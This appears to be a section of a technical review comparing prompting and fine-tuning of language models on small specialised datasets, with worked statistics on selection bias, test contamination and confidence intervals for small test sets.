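### Seizure outcomes in clinic notes

Ojemann, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers*, extracted from clinical notes whether a patient had had a seizure since the last visit or within the past year, whichever period was shorter. Three annotators had read each of 1,000 notes by epilepsy specialists. The team used 700 for training and 300 for testing.

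A BERT model trained on all 700 notes reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for Llama 2 13B with the best zero-shot prompt. BERT did worse than Llama when trained on 140 notes or fewer, and was significantly better only with 420 or more. Each note had three readers, so labelling 420 notes took 1,260 readings.

The exact crossover is uncertain because the significance tests treated 15 resamples of the same test notes as separate measurements, which exaggerates the evidence. The 10-point gap with 700 training notes is much harder to attribute to chance. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a stronger prompted model would probably raise the crossover.

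Better instructions helped Llama far more than examples did. Its accuracy ranged from 50% to 74% across four zero-shot prompts, and the best one stated the note's date separately before the note itself. The team compared the prompts on the same 300 notes, so the 74% is probably a little optimistic. In a further experiment, the best prompt scored 76% without examples, 68% with three, 76% with five and 61% with eight.

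Even the zero-shot system needed some manual labelling. Llama often answered in sentences, so for each such experiment the team sorted by hand 600 of its answers into "yes", "no" and "unclear", and trained another BERT model to sort the rest. Sorting these answers takes much less expertise than reading a clinic note.

BERT no longer led on 100 notes by neurologists who did not specialise in epilepsy, scoring 67% to Llama's 76%. On 100 notes by other clinicians, the two were close, at 52% and 49%. BERT had been trained only on specialists' notes, so it may have partly learned their way of writing.

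### Infection symptoms in Japanese notes

Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, extracted symptoms, dates and vaccination history from primary-care notes. They had 622 notes for training and 151 for evaluation. The few-shot prompts contained 18 examples, while fine-tuning used 500 of the training notes and kept the other 122 for validation. These are the macro F1 scores over nine categories of information:

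| | 18 examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.613 | 0.822 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.863 | 0.906 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.875 | not tested |

The fine-tuned 27B model scored 0.030 higher than Claude, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.035 to 0.140, so the study doesn't show which was better. Fine-tuning helped the 2B model about five times as much as the 27B model, so a hospital that can run only a small model has much more reason to fine-tune.

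The physicians also wrote search rules, which scored 0.685 overall. The rules equalled the fine-tuned 27B model on fatigue and pain, which doctors describe in standard phrases. For the date symptoms began, the rules scored 0.168 and Claude scored 0.895.

Choosing the 18 examples required labelling many more than 18 notes. Yoshihara and colleagues made sure that every item, such as cough or rash, was present in at least one example, but only one of the 622 training notes mentioned an abnormal sense of smell. Someone labelling the notes in random order would need to read about 310 of them, on average, to find that note. The team dropped zero-shot prompting because its output often broke the required format, so the study can't show how much the examples helped.

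The advantage of fine-tuning open models is clearer with more labels. Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, tested 11 open models on notes from a Colombian psychiatric hospital. With up to five examples of each concept, such as guilt or delusions, macro F1 ranged from 0.2 to 0.74. After fine-tuning on 1,477 notes, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.86.

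### Comparisons with equal numbers of labels

In the clinical comparisons above, the tuned model learned from far more labels than the prompt contained. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) gave both approaches the same number of labels. The task was to recognise sentences that describe a patient negatively, for instance by using "noncompliant" as a reproach.

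With 4, 8 and 16 labels per class, few-shot Llama 3 beat the best SetFit model by 21.2%, 21.4% and 12.3%. Each result is an average over five random draws of examples, so a lucky draw is unlikely to explain the lead. On RAFT, SetFit had beaten few-shot GPT-3 with 50 labels per task. The order probably reversed in part because Llama 3 is newer than GPT-3.

The best zero-shot model had an F1 of 0.858, and the best prompt with 32 labels reached 0.901. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, scored 0.931, or 0.03 higher, after training on 3,543 labelled sentences, more than 100 times as many as the prompt used.

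*Large Language Model Few-Shot Learning for Predicting Individual Treatment Response* also reports better results from prompting, but on much weaker evidence. Given data on 70 autistic adults in a trial of a mindfulness app, a language model predicted who would benefit with an accuracy of 0.867, compared with 0.733 for a random forest. Those figures match 13 and 11 correct predictions out of 15, or 26 and 22 out of 30, so the difference could be two or four people. The researchers had also used methods trained on labels to help choose the language model's seven input variables.

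Few-shot prompting can also compete with a fully trained small model. In *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B with 10 to 20 examples in its prompt classified software requirements 1% better than a fine-tuned BERT model. A program chose those examples by the words they contained, so the method needed a larger pool of labelled examples to choose from.

### Tables with few labelled rows

Some specialised data come as tables, with one row per patient or customer. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) introduces TabLens, a benchmark that tests when a language model can replace labelled rows. It mainly compares language models with TabPFN-3 Plus, a model for tables that takes labelled rows as input, much as a language model takes examples in its prompt. It measures performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive row above a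 random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

On 32 real datasets, zero-shot GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.71 to 0.72 and TabPFN with 16 labelled rows averaged 0.73 to 0.75, depending on which of the paper's two sets of averages is used. This comparison somewhat favours the language models. Grushina and colleagues subtracted every score below 0.5 from 1, so that 0.4 became 0.6. A team with no labels couldn't do this, because it wouldn't know that the ranking was reversed.

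Additional labels helped TabPFN much more than Qwen3-8B. On the 24 established datasets, TabPFN's score rose from 0.696 with four labelled rows to 0.772 with 16 and 0.845 with 64. Qwen3-8B gained 0.035 from its first four examples, but only 0.021 when the number of examples increased from 16 to 64.

Giving Qwen3-8B real column names and an explanation of the task raised its zero-shot score by 0.132, nearly four times the gain from four examples. With 64 examples in the prompt, the same information raised the score by only 0.023.

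The language models had the advantage on free text. Grushina and colleagues kept only the text columns, such as product reviews, from eight industrial datasets. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.687 without examples, while TabPFN scored 0.539 with 16 labelled rows.

They also propose predicting whether zero-shot prompting will work from roughly how many independent numbers it takes to describe a row, and consider it most promising when that count is below about nine. But the threshold comes from artificial tables with masked column names, on which their reported zero-shot scores never exceeded about 0.61. It is a doubtful guide to real tables, where a column name such as "blood pressure" lets the model use what it already knows.

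### A zero-shot model in 24 published studies

In the broadest recent test, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (November 2026), Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the model in each of 24 papers from 2024 to 2026 with Jev, a commercial "typed decision model". The user gives Jev an input, a question and the permitted answers, and it returns a probability for each answer. They gave Jev the papers' own label definitions but no examples. They kept the original metrics and, where they could, the original test data, and counted a score as a match if it was at most 0.5 points below the published one.

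Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets. These were all eight where the original method had not learned from the paper's labels, but only four of the 38 where it had. Jev equalled the published score of 90.8 for labelling sentences in biomedical texts. It scored 52.0 against a published 77.0 for labelling the parts of Indian court judgments, and 32.9 against 54.0 for coding reports about medical devices, which had 1,154 possible codes.

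Šuppa and Kopčan classified each of the 34 shortfalls by its main cause. They attributed 18 to annotation conventions that the label names did not state. In one dataset, for example, annotators applied "Incitement to Violence" to posts that promoted hate groups. Jev applied the label only in its literal sense and used it for 85 posts, while the annotators had used it for 150. Of the other 16 shortfalls, four were attributed to very large sets of labels and one to Jev's rounding of probabilities, and 11 had other or unclear causes.

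These causes are partly a matter of judgement, since a language model drafted them and an author changed seven of the 34. A more direct test found a smaller effect. Adding sentences that stated the conventions raised scores by an average of 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4), while fully rewriting the questions raised them by 14.4. Stating the conventions evidently helps, but most of the improvement came from other changes to the questions.

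The study then used 500 training labels in three ways on 13 tasks, most of which it had chosen because Jev did badly on them. It measured how much of the gap each method closed. On a task about whether posts support or oppose something, Jev scored 60.7 and the published method 81.2. Better questions raised Jev to 77.0, which closed 16.3 of the 20.5 points, or 80%. These are the results for all 13 tasks:

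| Use of the labels | Median share of the gap closed | Tasks on which it matched the published method |
|---|---|---|
| Better questions for Jev | 72% | 3 |
| Fine-tuning a small model | 59% | 3 |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 97% | 6 |

All three methods also used a validation set, which brought the total to between 876 and 1,500 labels. The search for better questions used a language model to propose new ones and a program to keep those whose answers best predicted the training labels. The program could also add eight labelled examples similar to each input. In one complete run of the search, it added them for only six of the 13 tasks, so examples were often not the best addition to the prompt.

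Šuppa and Kopčan developed the search partly on the test data of eight tasks, which could have inflated its results. When they applied the finished search to five more tasks, the median was again 72%. They also picked many of the papers as likely hard cases, so the 12 matches out of 46 are not an estimate for published classifiers in general.

### Conditions that favour each option

With a few dozen labels, prompting a current model is usually better than training a small one. It is less clear whether to include examples, since better instructions helped more than examples with the seizure notes and several of the tables. A team can try improving the instructions first, which leaves more labels for testing. Pecher and colleagues also recommend prompting for tasks without fixed classes, such as summarising, because fine-tuning would need a large dataset.

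A zero-shot prompt may be enough when the labels are used in their ordinary sense. Jev matched the published method on five of the six test sets that had only two labels. Most of these sets involved a simple question, such as whether a statement was true. However, Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell from a task's description whether its labels were used in their ordinary sense. A trial costs only about $0.05 per 1,000 items, but a team still needs labelled items to judge the result.

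The case for fine-tuning is strongest when a team has several hundred labelled examples and the annotators followed unwritten rules. In the rare-disease texts, for example, fine-tuning taught a model to distinguish symptoms from signs, which prompts with up to 16 example documents failed to do. Fine-tuning also suits tasks with hundreds of possible labels. Jev matched none of the five published methods that chose among more than 300 labels.

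Small trained models also keep an advantage in languages that large models handle less well. On most of the Maltese tasks in *MELABenchv1* (2025), they did much better than prompted models, although adding one example to the prompt narrowed the gap.

Equipment and privacy may decide the choice between a small model and a large one. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B took about an hour per task and needed 56 GB of memory on a high-end processor. The small models took about a third of the time. Both kinds can run inside a hospital. The search for better questions needed no such equipment, but it sent texts to an outside company.

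A team that has fine-tuned a model probably doesn't need examples in the prompt. In *Adapting Generative Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, Vithanage, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on Australian aged-care notes. Two or three examples raised F1 by 19%, and fine-tuning on almost 3,000 notes raised it by 29%. Adding the examples to the fine-tuned model's prompt made no significant difference.

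## Labelled data used beyond the examples shown

A fair comparison between few-shot prompting and fine-tuning has to count every label each method used. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) made this point in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, where they introduced the term "true few-shot learning". They noted that GPT-3's developers had tried different wordings and numbers of examples on validation data and kept what worked. They called this "tuned few-shot learning" and argued that it should be compared with a method that trains on both the prompt examples and the validation labels.

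### Choosing a prompt with five labels

Perez and colleagues tested two methods for picking a good prompt using only the five labelled examples that the prompt would contain.

One was leave-one-out cross-validation, the method behind the GPT-3 entry on RAFT. For each held-back example, software records the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right label. The team then picks the wording with the lowest average loss. Here is an invented case with two wordings, with logarithms to base 2:

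| Probability of the right label | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Ex. 5 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Wording B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

Cross-validation picks A, although B did better on four of the five examples. With so few labels, one unusual example can determine the choice. Counting right answers instead would often produce ties, because five examples allow only six different scores.

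The other method, minimum description length, treats prediction as data compression. The model predicts the first label with no examples in the prompt and each later label with all the earlier examples included. The losses add up to the number of bits needed to record all five labels for someone who has the same model and texts. A wording that needs fewer bits captures more of the pattern in the labels, so it should also predict new labels better. The method needs only one pass through the model, but its early predictions use few or no examples.

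The main test ran nine models, with 82 million to 175 billion weights, on LAMA, a benchmark of facts such as where a person was born. It covered 41 types of fact, with about 12 candidate wordings for each. On average, both methods chose wordings that were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best candidate. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

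The choice was also unreliable. For most model sizes, the chosen wording beat the average one only about 56% of the time and had roughly a 27% chance of losing about 13 points. Using up to 40 labels did not consistently improve results in the models tested, and neither did more computation.

Perez and colleagues found the same problem with the training settings of ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a model on 32 examples. ADAPET averaged 77.2 on eight language tasks with the settings that did best on validation labels. Choosing the settings by cross-validation gave 73.0 and by description length 73.4, both slightly below the 73.9 for an average setting. ADAPET's lead over the earlier method PET, which had scored 74.1, therefore depended on labels that a team with 32 examples would not have.

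Schick and Schütze replied that a team may not need to choose between prompts. They wrote 23 prompts for each of three classification tasks and combined them with PET. The combination beat the best single prompt, four prompts were nearly as good as 23, and adding many nonsense prompts did little harm. However, PET fine-tunes a model for each prompt and uses these models to label extra texts (1,000 per task in these experiments), so the result doesn't show that combining prompts works equally well when the model's weights stay fixed.

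### Where the other labels come from

A large example pool is the easiest source of extra labelled data to spot, as with the 729 labelled documents that supplied examples for the rare-disease prompts. The pool can also matter when every query gets the same examples. In *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (2024), the final prompt has four examples, but the method finds them by testing candidates from a set of 50.

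Validation labels are easier to overlook because they never appear in a prompt. *A Sequential Optimal Learning Approach to Automated Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses 10 demonstration examples and up to 100 further labelled items to choose the instruction. The method in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) rewrites instructions using 100 to 300 labelled examples, half to find the model's mistakes and half to choose between the revisions.

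A team that uses no validation labels of its own can still benefit from those of earlier researchers if it copies a prompt or setting they tuned on the same benchmark. Perez and colleagues therefore advise against reusing such settings. They also note that results described as zero-shot can depend on labels. OpenAI's image classifier CLIP is known for its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, but its developers tuned the prompts and label names on ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples.

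Papers often leave out the information needed to detect this. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) sampled 20 conference papers from 2023 on few-shot prompting. Three said they reported the highest score from several prompts, and only one of those said how many times it had used the validation set.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a team writes 20 prompts that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each one on 100 items. As in the earlier example, luck with the test items gives each measured accuracy a standard error of 4 percentage points, so some prompts will score 84% and others 76%. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of 20 errors is 1.87 standard errors above zero on average. The expected score of the best prompt is therefore

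0.80 + 1.87 × 0.04 ≈ 0.875

The team would report about 87.5% for a prompt that gets 80% of new items right. This upward error, called selection bias, grows slowly with the number of prompts, from 4.7 points for five to 10 points for 100. Testing on 400 items instead of 100 halves the bias.

Yauney and Mimno give an exact formula for the distribution of the best score when the prompts' errors are independent. If F(k) is the probability that one prompt gets at most k items right, the probability that the best of t prompts gets at most k right is F(k)^t. For the 20 prompts above, this gives an average best score of just over 87%, so the bell curve is a good approximation.

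They used the formula to calculate the expected score of the best of many random guessers. For ten guessers answering 100 questions with two possible answers each, it is 57.5%. They then examined 288 results from small models, each the best score from up to 200 choices of examples. Of these, 255 beat the usual chance level, but only 199 beat the score expected from the best of as many guessers as there were choices of examples.

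### Why shared test items reduce the bias

The example assumed independent errors, but a team normally runs all its prompts on the same items. If those items happen to be easy, every prompt scores higher, which gives none of them an advantage. The winner depends only on the part of the error that differs between prompts. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the bias becomes

1.87 × 4 points × √(1 − ρ)

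| Correlation | Items that one prompt gets right and the other wrong | Expected score of the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 85.3% |
| 0.8 | 6.4% | 83.3% |
| 0.9 | 3.2% | 82.4% |

A team can measure the middle column directly. The model's answers may differ on very few items across 20 slight rewordings of one instruction, but on many items across 20 different sets of examples. The shared part of the error remains in the reported score, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

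Choosing the best prompt still helps when the prompts differ in true accuracy. Suppose their true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the errors in their measured scores have a correlation of 0.5. The part of the error that differs between prompts then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The measured scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 2.8²) = 4.1 points, so the best one is expected to be 1.87 × 4.1 = 7.7 points above the average. Real differences in accuracy account for 3² / (3² + 2.8²), or 53%, of that lead. The team would report 87.7% and get about 84.1% on new items, compared with an average of 80% for a prompt chosen at random.

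Selection bias also affects Perez and colleagues' main result. They appear to have picked the best wording for each type of fact by its accuracy on 120 test questions and then reported that same accuracy. Some of the best wording's lead of 5 to 7 points is therefore luck. The two selection methods still look weak, because they also did little better than a random choice.

The same thing happens when many teams compete on one test set, even if each team uses it only once. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the bias for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with results for 173 systems. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the systems on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After adjusting for sample size, they put the bias at 0.9 points for the two leaders, which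 both scored 79.2%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Most specialised test sets have far fewer than 500 items, but also far fewer competitors.

Even with an unbiased score for one chosen prompt, another team can't tell what performance to expect if it repeats the search with its own labels. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines this expected performance as the average on new data over all the labelled samples the search might have started from. In their experiments, reporting the chosen prompt's score instead could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

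### Automatic prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured selection bias in current software. GEPA, one of the programs they tested, has a language model read mistakes and rewrite the instruction, and then returns the version with the best validation score. The model doing the tasks was Qwen3.5-4B, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the revisions. These are the average gains with 16 validation items, in percentage points:

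| | Gain on the validation items | Gain on 600 other items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (50 types of question) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (bank queries) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points, but the larger validation set did not lead GEPA to much better instructions. In longer runs on TREC, the real gain was 18.5 points with 16 validation items and 19.0 with 256. For the same amount of computation, GEPA could try about ten times as many instructions with the smaller set, which may have made up for the less reliable scores.

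This advantage didn't extend to every optimiser. MIPROv2, which searches among a fixed set of instructions, had a real gain on TREC of 5.8 points with 16 validation items and 11.4 with 256. The starting point also mattered. When GEPA started from the best program it had already found, its score on 16 validation items rose by a further 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

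Optimising a prompt can make it worse. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA's revisions, based on 30 training examples, lowered the score from 62.4% to 34.0%. The test set had only 50 items, but a 28-point drop is too large to attribute to its small size.

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) studied how individual answers change when GPT-5 rewrites a prompt after reading another model's mistakes. One task was to decide whether a piece of evidence is hearsay under US law. GPT-5 expanded the original one-sentence instruction into a six-step procedure with a list of common exceptions. GPT-4.1 Mini's validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%, or from 19 to 24 of 25 items. On the test set, the number of correct answers rose from 35 to 36 of 49, with seven answers corrected and six newly wrong.

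The rules were probably tailored to the particular cases GPT-5 had seen. In another experiment on the same task, Mitra and Mahmud deliberately let GPT-5 read the test items. Accuracy on those items reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld the items. A researcher who reads test errors and adds a rule for each one risks inflating accuracy in the same way, even if no test item appears in the prompt.

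Hearsay was an extreme case. Across 17 optimised prompts, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items, though in some runs the test gain was larger. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 24 validation tasks to choose a prompt that raised the score on 500 new tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, although the validation gain was larger. A small validation set can also miss real differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development items right but differed by more than eight points on 120 new ones.

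These experiments partly update the conclusion from 2021. A current optimiser can find a much better instruction with few validation items, especially if the original was poor, but the validation score is a bad estimate of the improvement. None of the experiments was true few-shot. Hu and Tang's version of GEPA, for instance, also had 256 labelled training items for finding mistakes. The experiments did not test whether cross-validation on five examples would still fail with the strongest models of 2026.

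### A one-point lead in software requirements

*The Few-shot Dilemma*, by Tang and colleagues at Siemens, shows how these problems affect a published record. Its main task was to sort software requirements into functional ones, which describe what a program should do, and non-functional ones, which cover qualities such as security and speed. The dataset, PROMISE, has about 625 requirements, of which 255 are functional. The published precision and recall scores are consistent with about 370 being non-functional.

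Tang and colleagues first drew examples from 80% of the dataset and tested on the other 20%. They ran seven models with three ways of choosing examples and eight numbers of examples, from 0 to 160, for a total of 168 runs. They then tested each model with its best number of examples, using tenfold cross-validation on the whole dataset. Llama 3.1 8B scored 95% with 10 to 20 examples per prompt, compared with 94% for the best fine-tuned BERT model.

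One percentage point of 625 requirements is about six. The scores are weighted F1 scores, but treating them as accuracies from independent samples gives a rough standard error for the difference:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 625 + 0.94 × 0.06 / 625) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points

The one-point lead is smaller than one standard error. Rounding adds doubt, because scores published as 95% and 94% could differ by almost nothing or by nearly two points. A paired comparison could be more precise, since both systems classified requirements from the same dataset. If they disagreed on 5% of the requirements, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, and the lead would still be unclear. Finding out how often they disagreed would require both systems' individual answers, and the BERT scores came from an earlier paper.

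The 168 runs add less bias than might be expected from so many. The first round tested on about 125 requirements, where a score near 95% has a standard error of about 2 points, so luck could easily have influenced the choice of settings. The second round removed much of this bias by testing those settings on the full dataset, about four-fifths of which had not been in the first test set. Highlighting the best of seven models in the final table still adds some bias, which could raise the top score by a few tenths of a point when several models are close.

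The result is good evidence that a prompted 8-billion-weight model can roughly equal a fine-tuned BERT model on this task. It doesn't establish that the prompted model is better. It also doesn't establish that 10 to 20 labels are enough, because the examples in each round of cross-validation could be drawn from about 560 labelled requirements. On the harder task of sorting the requirements into 12 classes, the best fine-tuned model scored 96% and the best prompted one 92%.

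The paper also claims that too many examples make models worse, which it calls over-prompting. The evidence for this is mixed and varies by model. On PURE, a larger dataset of 6,118 labelled sentences, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined, while DeepSeek-V3 levelled off and Mistral 7B kept improving. In the 12-class task, the scores of Gemma and the two Llama models fell sharply, but the GPT models showed no significant drop and DeepSeek-V3 improved notably between 120 and 160 examples.

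Selection bias alone can produce a small decline like this. If a model is tested with eight different numbers of examples and all work equally well, one will still score highest by luck, and the scores after it will tend to be lower. This could explain the slight declines on PROMISE, which has 125 test items. It is less likely to explain declines on PURE, whose test set was about ten times as large, and it can't explain the sharp falls. Small models can clearly lose accuracy with long prompts on these tasks, but the results don't show that more examples are harmful in general.

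### Test data met in training

Contamination is the presence of test items or their labels in the data a model was trained on. Researchers usually can't inspect that data, so they may not know that some of the model's answers came from it. Suppose a model would get 80% of new items right but has memorised the labels of 10% of the test set. Its expected score is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. If it has memorised 30%, the expected score is 86%. Using a zero-shot prompt doesn't remove this effect, because the memorised labels are in the model's weights.

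Memorised answers could lower or raise the measured benefit of examples. A model that already reproduces many answers without examples has less room to improve, but examples from the dataset might also help it identify the dataset and reproduce more memorised labels.

The most direct check is to test the model on items published after its training cut-off, the date at which its training data ends. Grushina and colleagues included such tables in TabLens. If accuracy is much lower on the newer items, the model may have memorised some of the older ones. The newer items may instead be harder, which researchers can check with an older model whose cut-off precedes both sets. If only the newer model does much better on the older items, memorisation is the more likely explanation.

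This check is weak on small datasets. With 40 older and 40 newer items and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error of the difference is 9 points, so the check could not reliably detect a contamination effect of 5 points. Publication dates are also an imperfect guide, since a new dataset may reuse old texts, and a model with web search can find labels published after its cut-off.

Another method is to give the model the first half of a test item and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. If it does, that is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, but a failure is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model can memorise an item's label without being able to reproduce its text.

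An obscure specialised dataset probably has fewer copies online than a famous benchmark, which makes memorisation less likely, but one public file with the answers can be enough to contaminate a model. The labels for most RAFT tasks, for example, were already public. Many other specialised texts, such as court opinions and medical case reports, are public without the labels that a research team later adds, so a model's training data may include the texts but not the annotators' classifications.

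GPT-4o's scores on PROMISE, which has been a public benchmark for years, give no sign that the model relied on memorised labels. It scored 76% on the 12 original classes, and 90.5% after Tang and colleagues relabelled the requirements into nine broader classes according to a newer international standard. A model that had memorised the original labels should have done better with those. However, the broader classes also made the task easier, which may explain the higher score.

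A model is much less likely to have been trained on unpublished test data than on data that are published but obscure. The French hospital reports on rare diseases are a good example, because the team labelled them itself and ran the models on its own server. A team that sends its test items to a commercial service should check whether the provider may train on them, because the items could then end up in a later model's training data.

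## How much a small test set can show

Even if a team keeps its test items out of the model's training data and never uses them to choose a prompt, the score depends on which items happened to be in the test set. In a small set, this can change the score by many points.

### The uncertainty in one score

If a system labels 17 of 20 test reports correctly, its measured accuracy is 85%. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent items is

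standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 17 out of 20, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 20) = 0.080, or 8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval, the normal or Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, because 95% of a bell curve lies within that distance of its centre. Here it runs from 69% to 101%, which includes impossible scores above 100%.

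The normal interval fails when a system gets all 20 reports right. With p = 1 the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which rules out any lower accuracy. Yet a system with a true accuracy of 90% has a 12% chance of getting all 20 right.

The trouble comes from calculating the standard error at the observed score. The Wilson interval, from 1927, considers every possible true accuracy instead and calculates the standard error for each. It keeps the values that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors from the observed score. If the true accuracy were 64%, for example, the standard error would be 10.7 points, so a score of 85% would be only just within reach. Solving for the two limits gives

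centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 17 out of 20, the centre is 0.794 and the half-width is 0.154, so the interval runs from 64% to 95%.

A Bayesian calculation reaches almost the same answer by another route. It starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each true accuracy was before the test. If every value from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, the distribution after the test is

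Beta(1 + number right, 1 + number wrong)

With a uniform prior, 17 correct answers out of 20 give a Beta(18, 4) distribution for the true accuracy. The middle 95% of this distribution, called a 95% credible interval, runs from 64% to 95%. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in that range. The 95% Wilson confidence interval covers the same range, but its 95% means that the method should capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

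| Right answers | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 69% to 101% | 64% to 95% | 64% to 95% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% |
| 85 of 100 | 78% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 77% to 91% |

With 100 items, the three methods give nearly the same interval, but the uncertainty is still about seven points either way. None of these intervals accounts for variation due to the choice of prompt examples, or for the bias introduced when a team reports the best of several scores.

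### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the methods on simulated evaluations. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval for large samples.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 test sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), 80,000 in all, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy.

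Even with 100 test items, the normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller sets. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every size. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method whose coverage never falls below 95%, was usually wider than necessary. For 17 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 62% to 97%.

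Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. A bootstrap draws items from the test set at random, with replacement, to make thousands of new test sets, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of their scores. If the system got every item right, every resampled set also has a perfect score, so the interval again has no width. Researchers often use the bootstrap because it works with any measure, but the resampled sets can't contain kinds of error that were absent from the original small sample.

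The 92.5% is an average over all true accuracies, and the normal interval's coverage is much lower for very accurate systems. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that with fewer than 50 items and a high true score, coverage was often below 90% and sometimes around 60%, a problem that matters more as models improve. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated test sets with fewer than 100 items and likewise recommends the Wilson interval for a single accuracy and advises strongly against the bootstrap.

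Bowyer and colleagues respond to the argument that the normal interval is good enough when its assumptions hold. They say that nobody can know in advance how many items are enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large sets. They also reject the complaint that Bayesian methods need too much computation, since their slowest calculation took 0.2 seconds.

The more serious objection is that a Bayesian interval depends on its prior. Bowyer and colleagues used a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies as equally likely, so that the data would determine the result. They then tested this prior on simulated systems whose true accuracies clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. With few items the intervals were too wide, which is a safer error than being too narrow, and the problem faded as the number of items grew.

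A uniform prior has the same effect as adding one right and one wrong answer to the data, which changes the result little with 20 items but a lot with three. A strong prior is much riskier. A developer whose prior was equivalent to 90 right answers out of 100 would report an interval of 83% to 94% for the same 17 out of 20, and most of that precision would come from the prior.

### Items that come in groups

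All these formulas assume independent items. Test sets often contain several sentences from the same report or several reports on the same patient, and a model that misreads one doctor's abbreviations will tend to do so every time. Such items carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If each group has B items, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the effective number of items is roughly

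effective n = n / (1 + ρ(B − 1))

If a test set has 100 sentences, five from each of 20 patients, a correlation of 0.1 within patients reduces the effective sample size to 71, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it to 45.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly also produces grouped answers. Five runs on each of 40 reports give 200 answers about only 40 reports. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), where repeated trials shared a prompt and a game, intervals that accounted for this grouping were typically about four times as wide as the Wilson intervals that ignored it. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites earlier work in which the correct standard errors were more than three times as large as the usual ones.

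Correcting an interval for grouped items is difficult when there are few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard correction to the normal interval still gave intervals that were too narrow on small test sets. Only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group had the right coverage at every size. Anglin had better results with a simple Wilson interval that uses the effective number of items and adjusts further for the small number of people. Its coverage was close to 95% with samples of 5 to 50 people.

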